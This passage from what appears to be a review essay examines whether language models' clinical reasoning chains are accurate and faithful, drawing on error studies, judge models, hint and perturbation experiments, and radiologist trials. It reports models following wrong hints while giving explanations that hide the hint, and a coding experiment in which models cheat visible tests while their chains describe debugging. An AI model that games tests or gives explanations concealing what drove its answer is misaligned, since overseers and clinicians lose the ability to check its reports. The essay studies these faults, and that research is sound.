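- chose a second-choice drug for a skin and liver disorder because one blood value was normal
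- confused the properties of two enzymes
- sent a stable infant for heart surgery before trying medicine
- replaced a cholesterol drug when it could have treated the side effect

The researchers rated two of the seven as high risk, meaning that a patient could lose life or limb within hours or days.

Wrong answers had longer reasoning chains, averaging 8,118 characters against 3,648 for right answers. Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence. That seems premature with only seven wrong answers, especially since harder questions probably produce both more text and more mistakes. If lengths roughly follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads they report, flagging chains longer than 5,000 characters would flag about five of the seven wrong answers and about 25 right ones.

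The study also shows how unreliable one reviewer's labels can be. It says in one place that the model correctly attributed the patient's flushing to the cholesterol drug and ruled out a rare tumour, but elsewhere it lists attributing the flushing to a rare tumour as the critical failure. It also contradicts itself about the enzymes. These contradictions occur even though the researchers studied the seven chains closely and knew that each had ended in a wrong answer.

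Kenaston and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to reason step by step about 40 real patient notes on breast and pancreatic cancer, and sorted the errors in 600 responses into nine types. They then applied this scheme to 822 responses about 24 real patient notes on prostate cancer, from which they had removed the doctors' own assessments and plans. Across both sets, 23.1% of responses contained an error.

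The team named several error types after human biases. Anchoring, for instance, means sticking with early information despite later evidence. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) gives the example of a patient with epilepsy who collapses. A heart tracing shows a dangerous block, but the model answers "seizure". Such names describe the text and needn't imply anything humanlike inside the model. To identify "confirmation bias", reviewers asked whether the response had skipped checking that the information fit the answer.

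Simple reading was a large source of error. Between 20% and 27% of responses were wrong on questions that the prostate notes answered. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, recommending treatment was no more error-prone than extracting facts.

Clinicians who didn't know about the error labels also rated 487 treatment recommendations. The recommendations with reasoning errors scored lower for their likely effect on patients and departed more often from US cancer guidelines. This is the most direct evidence in the three studies that reasoning errors accompany worse advice, but it comes from one model, now several generations old.

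### Do newer models reason better?

Models from late 2025 and 2026 make better recommendations, but their intermediate steps are still not as good as their recommendations. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on blistering diseases of the mouth, assessors found Claude Opus 4.7's advice on managing the patient appropriate in every case and Gemini Pro 3's in 98%. They rated the reasoning as good in only 61% of cases for Claude and 40% for Gemini. They rated nearly all the rest as middling, though four Gemini responses and no Claude responses were rated poor.

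Models also do worse when they don't have all the facts at once. In *ASCENT*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) split exam questions into the stages of a hospital record and asked models for the suspected diagnoses at each stage. Even strong reasoning models that did well on the complete questions had a lot of room for improvement. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, did worse still. When a model had to build on its own earlier impressions, its errors carried forward. The scores may be a little harsh, since they compare each answer with one expert list and other lists could be defensible.

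The same project had a more encouraging result when DeepSeek-R1 drafted step-by-step reasoning for 558 of the questions, using existing worked solutions. Medical reviewers left 57.1% of the drafts unchanged and heavily rewrote 17.5%, though automation bias may have led them to miss some faults.

Newer models can be more prone to a given fault than older ones. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* reports anchoring in 26.4% of cases for GPT-5.1 and 23.6% for Grok 4, compared with 6.9% for the older DeepSeek R1. In one case, Grok 4 settled on a neurological explanation and dismissed a contradictory circulation finding as a narrowed artery near the collarbone. A reader without the relevant specialist knowledge might well accept that explanation.

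The largest test of 2026 models shows that a rubric can miss the main problem. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases. The models had to request each piece of information before committing to a diagnosis and a treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%, and the average was 56%. Yet when the researchers graded the reasoning chains with the R-IDEA rubric, 91% passed the threshold for high quality.

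The abstract overstates the case when it calls the chain scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, since models with better chains tended to have better answers (a correlation of 0.56). It is more telling that models requested about 57% of the available information in the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results that decide treatment became available. A model can summarize its evidence very well without having gathered enough of it. A separate search found reasoning errors in only 8.8% of the chains, but it did not count incomplete investigations or missed findings, because the benchmark measured those elsewhere.

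An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the grading in this study, and one of the researchers checked a sample of 50. Two of the three models with the highest chain scores were also made by Anthropic, which could be a coincidence or could reflect bias in the grader. The researchers had to leave out the GPT-5 and Gemini models because their vendors return only summaries of their reasoning, so the grades don't cover some of the most widely used systems.

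### Using a model as the grader

Doctors can't grade every chain a hospital produces, so there is a strong case for automating the work. The difficulty is that a model acting as judge may accept the same plausible mistakes as the model it is judging. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tried to solve this by giving the judge an expert's solution to compare against. Their MedThink-Bench contains 500 hard questions in ten areas of medicine, and experts wrote out the necessary steps for each. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question, the model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time. For each step it answers yes or no to whether the explanation supports it. The score is:

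R = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

Suppose an expert writes five steps for the enoxaparin case: take the weight of 50 kg from the chart, choose the Cockcroft-Gault formula, calculate a clearance of 21, compare it with the threshold of 30, and give 30 mg. The invented chain supports only two of these steps, the formula and the threshold, so it scores 2/5.

For the twelve models in the test, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. The judge's ranking of the models scored 0.88 for agreement with the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Without the expert steps, agreement fell to 0.06, roughly what a random ranking would give. The judge without the steps was also far too generous, giving every model between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Even with the expert steps, very small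 judge models were too lenient.

Correlation ignores constant bias, so a judge that scored every chain exactly 0.2 higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* therefore calls the result promising but unsettled, and cites an audit of 21 judge models in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement. The judge also made mistakes on individual steps. On average, the experts would not have credited about 15% of the steps the judge credited, and the judge missed about 16% of the steps they did credit. In one case, it credited a line of reasoning that the model had later rejected.

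The formula also has no penalty for extra steps, because it measures only what the explanation covers. If the invented chain had the correct weight, clearance and dose, it would score 5/5 even with "At her age comfort matters more than survival" still in it. Zhou and colleagues list fairness and potential harm among the qualities they don't yet assess.

The method also needs an expert solution for each question, which a new patient's case won't have. It can help a hospital choose between models or test an update, but checking a live case requires a judge that works without an expert solution. Kenaston and colleagues tried three general-purpose models in that role, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models agreed with the human reviewers on 87% to 95% of the sound responses, but gave the same label as the reviewers to only 25% to 44% of the faulty ones.

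Zheng and colleagues did better by training a model to judge the steps. They took 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain and a copy containing planted errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the material. Their score gives equal weight to recognising wrong steps and recognising right ones. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. Their much smaller model, trained on similar examples, scored 86.6% and could check new chains without an expert solution. But it still failed to catch nearly half of the missing prerequisite steps and about a third of the missing safety checks. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot than planted ones.

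### What the rubrics leave out

Those gaps matter because omissions may be more common than false statements. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a study of five difficult scenarios in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. An ordinary average hides these failures because ten minor details can outweigh one missing warning. The review proposes capping the whole score when a model misses a safety-critical item.

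It also found no tool that tests whether a model detects when a later record replaces an earlier one. If the woman's chart has both an old weight and a current one, a reasoning chain that uses the old weight exactly as recorded could pass a check for invented facts and still produce the wrong dose.

Models also often misstate uncertainty. The review cites a study of 1,200 clinical documents in which models kept the original degree of doubt less than half the time. For example, they turned a "possible" finding into a definite one. Researchers have only begun to test whether reasoning changes when it should, by altering one fact in a case and checking whether the diagnosis changes accordingly. No rubric can establish from the text alone whether the written steps produced the answer.

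### If the answer is right anyway

A patient benefits from a correct diagnosis whatever steps led to it, and the MedThink-Bench results support this objection to judging models by their steps. Of the twelve models tested, MedGemma-27B, a fairly small Google model, got the highest expert score for its explanations, 0.76, but answered only 38% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 scored lower for reasoning but answered 69% correctly. A hospital that chose by reasoning scores alone would have picked the model that was wrong more often. When a hospital chooses between systems, correct answers should count for more than good steps, as long as the test cases resemble its own patients.

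On the ward, though, the doctor deciding about the enoxaparin injection has no answer key. She can check whether 40 mg is right only by going through the steps that lead to it, and she can compare a weight with the chart straight away. If the pattern that Kenaston and colleagues found holds for newer models, a bad step is also a warning about the advice that follows.

A false step can also do harm of its own. The invented test in the tumour case was for AFP, a protein that some tumours release and that doctors measure to track treatment. If the made-up value gets into the patient's record, a doctor who later compares a real result with it could wrongly conclude that the tumour is responding.

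## Whether the chain shows what produced the answer

Suppose the model had got everything right for the 82-year-old woman, from her weight to the 30 mg dose, and a pharmacist who checked every line found no errors. Suppose also that the model recommends 30 mg for every woman over 80, and that for one with healthy kidneys it would have given another plausible reason, such as frailty. The chain would be correct and convincing, but it would have had no effect on the dose, because the model would have recommended 30 mg without it.

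The pharmacist's check establishes step validity, and the chain is plausible because it satisfies her. But a valid and plausible chain may still not be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. A chain can also be faithful when it is wrong. In the original faulty chain, the model may have actually used 80 kg to calculate the clearance. If so, the chain is useful to an auditor, because correcting the weight would correct the dose.

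*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a chain as faithful if it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, even if it doesn't record everything that happens inside the model. Explanations of even simple sums can fail this test. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked how it had got the answer, the model described only adding the digits and carrying the one. That arithmetic is correct, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation that it left out the lookup.

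### Three conditions for a faithful chain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question of the route that information takes. Call the prompt P (here, the question and the patient's data), the chain C and the answer A. In a faithful case the information goes from P to C to A. In an unfaithful one, some of it takes a shortcut from P straight to A. They set three conditions:

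sufficiency: H(A | C) is low

completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

causal role: changing C changes A

H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading only the chain. For a particular chain it equals −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the possible answers, where p(a) is the probability of answer a given that chain. If the only candidates are 30 mg and 40 mg, and the chain ends "clearance 21, below 30, so reduce the dose", only one dose is possible and H is 0. H is 1 bit if the chain instead reads "considered kidney function and chose an appropriate dose", because both doses are then equally likely.

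I(P; A | C) is the extra information about the answer that the prompt gives to someone who already has the chain:

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

A reader who sees the woman's data as well as the vague chain can work out the dose, so the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0. The chain is incomplete because it lacks the 1 bit that the prompt supplies.

Jia and colleagues call the chain's causal role in producing the answer "necessity". The idle chain fails this condition. Reading a chain can't test for necessity, so an auditor has to change the chain and check whether the answer changes.

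These conditions can pass a chain that omits an important cause of the answer. A chain is always at least as complete as it is sufficient, because I(P; A | C) cannot exceed H(A | C). So if a misleading remark in the patient's notes leads the model to write a chain that argues firmly for the wrong dose, the chain determines the answer and passes as complete, even though it never mentions the remark. Barez and colleagues would fail that chain because they require it to disclose the important causes, and an auditor should probably do the same.

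### Removing the evidence

The simplest way to test whether a model's reasoning helped cause its answer is to remove some of the reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) did this with three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions from MedQA, a question set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave its answer with up to five steps of reasoning in a fixed format, so the study tested displayed explanations, not raw chains.

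Every step had to include an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced the quoted words in the question with "[REDACTED]", asked it again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed. Only about 10% to 12% of steps passed.

The method can't show that the other 90% had no effect on the answer, because it removes a piece of evidence from the question and the model can then write new reasoning from what remains. One of the questions describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which point to a rare inherited disease called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the hair and the blood cells were still there, and so were the words "due to his bacterial infections" in the next sentence. A good doctor would not change the diagnosis either. Exam questions often contain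 several clues to the same answer, and a model that really used all of them could score close to zero on this test. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence.

They also report that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, and take this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. The comparison is misleading because it sets two rates with very different bases side by side. ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Removals spoiled about 5% of the right answers and rescued about 31% of the wrong ones:

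spoiled: 0.05 × 92 ≈ 4.6 questions

rescued: 0.31 × 8 ≈ 2.5 questions

So removals did more harm than good, and accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. They also did more harm than good for Gemini, which fell from 89% to 84%, and for Claude, which fell from 86% to 78%. (The paper's text gives a much smaller drop for Claude than its results table does, but the table fits the other figures.) One would also expect a high rescue rate on questions where the model was already unsure, since almost any disturbance might make it switch to another option.

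### Adding a wrong hint

The hint experiment gives much stronger evidence because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question, where B was a wrong option, and asked the model to give two to four sentences of reasoning with its answer.

| | Right without a hint | Right with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanations found to mention the hint |
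|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | none |

Most of these answers had been right before the hint was added, and nothing else had changed. A physician reading ChatGPT-5's or Gemini's explanation would have seen a medical argument for the wrong option and no sign that it came from the hint. The researchers searched for mentions of the hint by matching phrases, so they may have missed a few subtle ones, but their manual checks found no errors.

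Claude was more open about the hints, but no more resistant to them. It followed the wrong hint in 80% of cases, whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, Claude didn't mention it.

The hint was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably have treated it as an instruction. Hospital notes contain less direct hints, such as a referral letter that names a diagnosis or a consultant's remark that a patient is "probably just anxious". Afolabi and colleagues didn't test those. It is often sensible to take such a remark seriously, but the explanation misleads an auditor if it presents the borrowed opinion as a conclusion from the evidence.

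Another kind of cue had almost no effect. The researchers showed the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asked a question whose right answer was a different option. The models wrongly picked B only 1% or 2% of the time. When Miles Turpin and colleagues used a similar cue on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in 2023, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Newer models may be less susceptible to this cue, or the medical questions may have been too easy to reveal its effect. In either case, results for one kind of cue don't apply to another.

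### What physicians and other readers noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also collected the three models' answers to 30 health questions posted on the internet forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

The physicians gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, against 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini, and judged its answers the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. Lay readers liked all three models' answers and gave ChatGPT-5 and Claude nearly equal scores for trustworthiness, 3.98 and 3.91. They found Gemini the easiest to understand and ChatGPT-5 the hardest, the reverse of the physicians' ranking for accuracy. Among ChatGPT-5's answers, those that physicians thought more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay readers to follow.

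The physicians read finished answers and judged whether the medicine was sound. Nothing they saw could have shown what produced the answers, so their ratings can't have assessed faithfulness, although the paper's abstract describes them that way. The ratings do show that lay readers' trust is a poor guide even to accuracy, which a physician can at least check.

### From "acute" to "chronic"

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested chains more directly by applying 30 kinds of edit to medical exam questions and to the chains that models wrote about them. Seventeen kinds altered the chain, for example by cutting it short or deleting a step, and thirteen altered the question. The study collected about 364,000 outputs from 14 models.

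One of their example questions is which drug doctors give to prevent acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that climbers get when they go up too fast. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, identified the condition in its chain and correctly picked acetazolamide. The researchers then changed one word so that the question was about chronic mountain sickness, a different illness that affects people who live at high altitude for years. In its new chain, the model began by explaining that mountain sickness is "also known as acute mountain sickness", reasoned about that, and picked acetazolamide again.

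Each such test measures whether the chain reflects the edit and whether the answer changes. Xu and colleagues scored the first by looking for the new word in the chain, then cross-tabulated the two outcomes for 10,615 edited questions from the eleven open models. The edits changed a patient's age or sex, negated a symptom or reversed a description of severity.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
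|---|---|---|
| **Chain registers the edit** | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| **Chain does not register the edit** | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They call the share in the bottom left cell the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR):

CDR = edits with no trace in the chain and no change in the answer / all edits counted

The mountain sickness example falls in that cell. Nine of the eleven models had a CDR between 68% and 96%. Two at the top of that range wrote chains of only about 21 words, which leaves little room for anything to show up in them. Without those two models, the overall rate is still 68.5%.

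Searching for a single word is a crude way to tell whether a model registered an edit, because a chain could include "a longer course of illness" without the word "chronic". Xu and colleagues therefore had another model judge by meaning whether each chain used the edit. The overall rate barely changed, to 74.3%.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small model trained on a larger one's reasoning, had a CDR of only 50.9%. This low rate is less encouraging for reasoning models than it looks, because in another 35.8% of cases the answer changed with no trace of the edit in the chain.

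### What an unchanged answer proves

Two clinicians re-examined 197 edited questions to test whether the edits should have changed the answers. In 98.5% of them, both judged that the original answer was still right or at least arguable. For example, acetazolamide is also a defensible choice for chronic mountain sickness. The CDR alone is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the new facts, because in most cases a careful doctor would also have kept the original answer.

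This weakens the CDR more than Xu and colleagues allow. They argue that a faithful chain should mention a changed fact even if the answer stays the same. But if the fact doesn't affect the answer, leaving it out doesn't hide a cause. Nobody expects a doctor to write "the patient is 72, not 55, and this doesn't matter". The mountain sickness chain had a worse fault, because it included the old fact as though it were still in the question, but the CDR counts that error the same way as a harmless omission.

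The clinicians' verdict was also less settled than the 98.5% figure suggests. Both were confident on only 60% of the questions that the original answer still held, and one of them rated 27% of the edited questions as semantically invalid. It is reasonable for a model to disregard a sentence that makes no sense.

In the right-hand column of the table, answers changed in 19.5% of cases, and the edit showed up in the chain in only about one in seven of those. If the edit caused the change, most of these chains left out the cause. But the models changed their answers about as often after edits that should have made no difference, such as an added sentence about a cousin's travels. Some of the changes are therefore likely to be instability, which no chain could explain. Both clinicians judged 10 of 75 changed answers to be harmful, so instability is a danger in itself.

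Two further tests don't depend on what the chain mentions. In one, the researchers damaged the chain by cutting it in half, deleting a step, altering a number, inserting an irrelevant remark or swapping two steps, then had the model continue from there. On average, accuracy hardly changed. For eleven of the fourteen models it changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points, and GPT-4o scored 85% before and after.

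Accuracy can stay steady even when many answers change, though, if some get better while others get worse. Mistral-7B changed its answer in 30% of cases when the researchers cut its chain short, and Llama-3.1-8B in 26%. Those chains evidently affected the answers, even if they didn't improve the score. Some of the changes to the chains were also very mild. The program that altered numbers could pick any number, even the "2" in "Step 2" of the mountain sickness chain. The model could also still read the question, so it could work out the answer from scratch.

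In the other test, the researchers asked the nine ordinary open models to answer without writing a chain. The typical model scored 0.4 points higher, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 12 points higher. This is the firmest of the results, and it fits the earlier point that most medical questions don't need written steps.

This finding is much less certain for the systems that hospitals buy. The eleven open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are commercial models, but the researchers had kept only their answers, so nobody could calculate a CDR for them. Every question was also multiple choice, a format that gives a model cues besides the chain. When the researchers shuffled the options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%. Free-text answers about a patient with a long and complicated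 history might depend far more on the chain, but the study did not test any.

Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean that the chain doesn't drive the answer. They consider this a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which would also require the chain to misdescribe what did drive the answer. They allow that a decorative chain may still help a reader check the answer.

### Explanations of chest X-rays

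A model that is given an image may also misreport how the image affected its answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, altering either the text or the image. It scored their explanations for clinical fidelity, attribution (whether the explanation identifies what influenced the answer) and how well the tone matched the model's confidence.

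Commercial models scored 25.0% on attribution and open models 1.4%, though some of the open models were just as accurate. A hospital that compared them on accuracy alone would have missed this difference, and even 25% is low. Cues in the text shifted the explanations more than cues in the image did, which is a problem for a system that is supposed to read the image. Models that acknowledged a planted cue didn't necessarily ground their explanation in the evidence.

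Four radiologists checked the scoring, which agreed well with their judgement on attribution (a rank correlation of 0.67), moderately on clinical fidelity (0.39) and hardly at all on confidence (0.09). The researchers advise caution about the scoring of confidence.

Tests on images can also make a chain look more faithful than it is. In *Position, Not Provenance*, a 2026 study of similar models, an editor changes one important clinical detail in a model's reasoning about an image, such as "left" to "right", so that someone relying only on the text would answer differently. If the model's answer then changes, the model may have used its reasoning, or it may simply have followed a confident statement it was given, as ChatGPT-5 did with the hints. The study aims to distinguish these two explanations, which a count of changed answers alone cannot do.

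### The case in defence of chains

Many medical researchers assume that a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues gathered 1,000 recent papers whose abstracts mention chains of thought. Of the 42 medical papers, 16 (38%) built a system around the chain and presented the chain as a way to interpret the model. The November 2026 version uses a stricter test, counting only papers whose central claims depend on the chain reflecting the model's computation. By that test, 14 of 35 medical papers (40%) qualified.

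These numbers are small, and GPT-4o classified the papers. For the first version, the researchers also classified 100 papers by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with them 83% of the time. The figure for autonomous vehicles dropped from 63% to 38% between the two versions, so the medical figure could easily have moved too. All the papers were about chains, so the 40% doesn't describe medical AI in general. Still, it seems safe to say that a sizeable share of researchers who build medical systems with chains assume, without testing it, that the chains show how the model reached its answers.

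The best reply to the pessimists is *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which argues that a chain can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it does say. A model's computation is spread over many parts working at once, so any short account of it in words must leave things out. On this view, failing to mention a hint may show only that the chain is incomplete.

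One study tested small models on general knowledge and science questions. When a hint changed the answer, the chain left out the hint at least 80% of the time, much as in earlier studies. The study then tested these supposedly unfaithful chains in other ways. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. Making a model unlearn a single step of its reasoning gave higher figures for some models. At least half of the chains from Llama-3.2-3B contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned. Part of a hint's effect on the answer also passed through chains that never mentioned the hint.

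Another of their results is less reassuring than it looks. When they let a model write 16 chains for the same question, the chance that at least one of them mentioned a professor's hint rose to about 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4b. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign that the model had merely left the hint out for brevity. But if each chain independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 would be:

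1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A clinician reads one chain, not sixteen. With two subtler kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference anyway.

So the defence succeeds against the claim that chains play no part in producing answers, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim more than that. It is less useful to an auditor, because a chain can help produce an answer and still leave out an important influence on it. Suppose a referral letter leads a model to write a chain that argues for the wrong diagnosis without mentioning the letter, and the model then gives that diagnosis because of the chain. The chain omits what the clinician most needs to know, which is that the letter led to the error. Barez and colleagues reply in their revised version that hint tests may overstate the problem but that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

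A different defence doesn't need faithfulness. A mathematical proof is valid however its author found it, and the first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a medical equivalent, in which a model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then justify it from textbook knowledge, which a doctor can verify. This defence seems right for the enoxaparin dose. If the weight, the formula, the arithmetic and the threshold are all correct, the label recommends 30 mg, and it makes no difference to this patient whether the model calculated the dose or used a crude rule about age.

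The argument gets weaker as the steps do less to determine the answer. Most diagnoses, and any recommendation about intensive care, rest on reasons that support a conclusion without proving it. A model could write several true sentences in favour of admitting the woman to intensive care, or several against, and a clinician who verified each one would still not know why the model had picked that side. The argument also doesn't work for the hospital's safety team, because a rule that gives 30 mg to everyone over 80 is harmless to this woman but wrong for the next woman over 80 whose kidneys are healthy.

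### Training models to use their chains

If models learn the shortcut from question to answer, developers may be able to train them out of it. Jia and colleagues tried to do this, but first they needed a measure that doesn't rely on planting a hint. They calculated how strongly tiny changes to the prompt would affect the answer, compared with tiny changes to the chain. A faithful model should be more sensitive to its chain than to the prompt.

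They checked this on two models whose behaviour with hints they already knew. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The new measure and H(A | C) both ranked the two models correctly, but an alternative measure of the chain's causal role ranked them in the wrong order. This is weak validation, because a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time.

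They trained the model with reinforcement learning. Their most successful change, called CoT Gradient, removes the direct contribution of the prompt and answer tokens, so that only the tokens in the chain directly shape the adjustments to the model. They compared it with ordinary training on three tasks.

The first was arithmetic with a professor's guess attached, and the guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to copy the guess and rarely mentioned it. With CoT Gradient, the model mentioned the guess much more often and also got more answers right when the guess was wrong.

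In a programming task, the model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. Models under every kind of training learned to cheat by listing the expected answers to those tests, and they passed only about a third of a hidden set of tests. After ordinary training, the chain almost never showed this cheating and described debugging instead. With CoT Gradient, the list of answers usually appeared in the chain as well, where a monitor could find it.

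The last task was the hardest test because the models trained on mathematics problems without hints and were given wrong hints only afterwards. Models trained with CoT Gradient and those trained the ordinary way followed the wrong hints about equally often, and were equally accurate without hints. As ordinary training went on, the chains showed less often that the model had followed a hint. With CoT Gradient, the hint left a visible trace in about 90% of the chains where the model had followed it.

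These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and none of the tasks was medical. But the method avoids the problem with training chains to look acceptable, because it rewards only the answer. If the result carried over to a hospital, the model might still repeat the wrong diagnosis from the referral letter, but the clinician would have a good chance of seeing the letter mentioned in its reasoning.

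## Whether clinicians catch errors when they are shown the reasoning

If a chain mentions the referral letter that misled the model, the clinician still has to notice this, see why it matters and overrule the diagnosis. Researchers have tested whether doctors do this by giving them AI advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without reasons. Doctors who see reasons sometimes diagnose more accurately, but this seems to be mostly because the reasons make them more willing to accept correct advice. There is little evidence that they catch more errors.

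### Following right advice and overriding wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is older than language models. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated hiring advice, quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues, who distinguish commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning.

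In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect or missing ones raised them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert about a bad prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without any software. A pharmacist who sees the invented patient's 40 mg order with no warning beside it is in the same position.

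Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was simulated, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they trust, but not how often a real system misleads them.

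A doctor who ignored every suggestion would never show automation bias, but would get no benefit from the AI either. The better goal is appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a common way to measure it with two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = wrong answers changed to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

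RSR = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, and could change their mind. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been wrong and the AI right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR, 64.3%). When the physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR, 64.6%) and gave it up in the other third or so.

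The physicians also judged whether each cited passage supported the AI's answer. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no passage supported the AI's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues warn that a citation on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well founded. That is plausible, but the groups are small and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer. Some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

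### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning steps more directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis with no time limit.

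One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. Where the table gives a range for how often radiologists followed the advice, the rate depended on whether the explanation was right.

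| | No AI | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of advice | – | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed a right diagnosis | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

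The step-by-step group did best. Its lead over the group without AI is fairly certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. Its lead over the diagnosis-only group was 7.2 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 14.2, so the true benefit of the steps could be close to nothing. Adjusting for the radiologists' experience and similar differences reduced this lead to 7.0 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful.

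Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that explaining the reasoning "helps physicians to identify and correct potential errors". If the reasoning steps had exposed errors, radiologists who saw them should have followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw only a diagnosis. They followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% for the diagnosis-only group, depending on the explanation. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis could also enter a different wrong one.

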